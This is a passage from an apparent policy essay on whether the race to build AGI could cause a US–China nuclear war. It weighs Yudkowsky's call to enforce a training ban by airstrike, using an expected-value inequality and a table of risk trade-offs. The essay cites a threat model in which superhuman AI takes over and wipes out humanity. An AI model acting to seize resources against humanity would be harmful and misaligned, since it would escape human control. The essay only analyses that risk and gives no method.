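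Human decisions would be the immediate cause of the war, but the race to build AGI would also be a cause if the war would not have happened without it. If China and the United States fought because one of them thought the other was months away from permanent dominance, the race would have caused the war, even if AI systems played no part in operating the weapons. It would not have caused a war over Taiwan that the two countries would have fought anyway. Historians use the same reasoning when they attribute wars to arms races.

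The objection is more persuasive about remedies. Making AI systems more obedient or more honest would do little to calm two governments that distrust each other, so preventing this kind of war may require more knowledge of diplomacy than of machine learning. The objection also implies that AGI can explain only part of the total nuclear risk. India and Pakistan have fought several wars in which AI played no part, and a future war between them could easily have nothing to do with AGI.

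### When preventing takeover makes nuclear war more likely

The fifth premise fails for some of the strictest proposals to prevent AI takeover. In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide ban on training the most powerful AI systems. He wanted governments to sign agreements and track the sale of advanced chips. If a country outside the agreement built a prohibited computing cluster, others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. He argued that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

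Yudkowsky argued that some people would survive a nuclear war, whereas nobody would survive superhuman AI built with anything like present methods. He was not proposing a nuclear first strike. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, restates his premise about AI. According to *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, the most likely result of rushing to build smarter-than-human AI is that it uses up the Earth's resources for some purpose of its own and wipes out humanity. The supplement adds that the book's title does not express complete certainty.

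Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how likely takeover is and how bad nuclear war would be by comparison. Let a be the number of percentage points by which enforcement lowers the chance of extinction by AI, w the number by which it raises the chance of nuclear war, and k the harm of a nuclear war as a share of the harm of extinction. Enforcement is worthwhile if:

a > k × w

The table shows the largest increase in the chance of nuclear war that would be worth accepting if enforcement removed all the risk from AI. The middle column counts only existential risk and assumes that 1% of nuclear wars are existential catastrophes, so k is 0.01. The last column counts only the 8 billion people alive today and assumes that a nuclear war kills 5 billion of them, so k is 0.625.

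| Chance of extinction by AI | Counting only existential risk | Counting only people alive today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38%, superforecasters' median | 38 points | 0.6 points |
| 3%, AI experts' median | Any increase | 4.8 points |
| 10%, close to Hubinger's estimate | Any increase | 16 points |

If only existential risk counts, even the superforecasters' low estimate would justify a 38-percentage-point rise in the chance of a war that might kill billions. Many readers will see this as a reason not to count only existential risk. If the lives of people alive today also matter a great deal, Yudkowsky's proposal makes sense only to someone who, like him, thinks AI takeover is fairly likely.

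The table's figures favour enforcement because they assume it succeeds completely. Destroying a data centre would probably delay a project without ending it, as critics of deterrence by sabotage have argued. If a strike removed only a tenth of the risk from AI, every finite figure in the table would fall to a tenth of its value. A war might also make governments more desperate to build powerful AI, and enforcement might then not reduce the risk of takeover at all. Mazarr's alternative, a promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects, would avoid this danger but would give neither country a way to stop a reckless project by force.

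If a government ruled out any risk of war, a nuclear-armed rival could ignore every limit on AI. A threat to use force might never have to be carried out if everyone believed it. But a threat meant to stop a nuclear power from building AGI has to be frightening, so it could cause the same alerts and misread signals that lead to accidental war.

Enforcing limits on AI conflicts most with avoiding nuclear war when the country that breaks the limits has nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre in a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would still be an act of war, but it would be much less likely to lead to a nuclear exchange. An agreement that both China and the United States accepted would cover most of the world's leading AI projects and remove the most dangerous potential targets for such an attack. It would also slow the race that might otherwise bring the two countries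 to a crisis. The hardest case would be a secret project by one of them after both had signed, because the other would have to decide, on incomplete evidence, whether the AI was a greater danger than a war to stop it.
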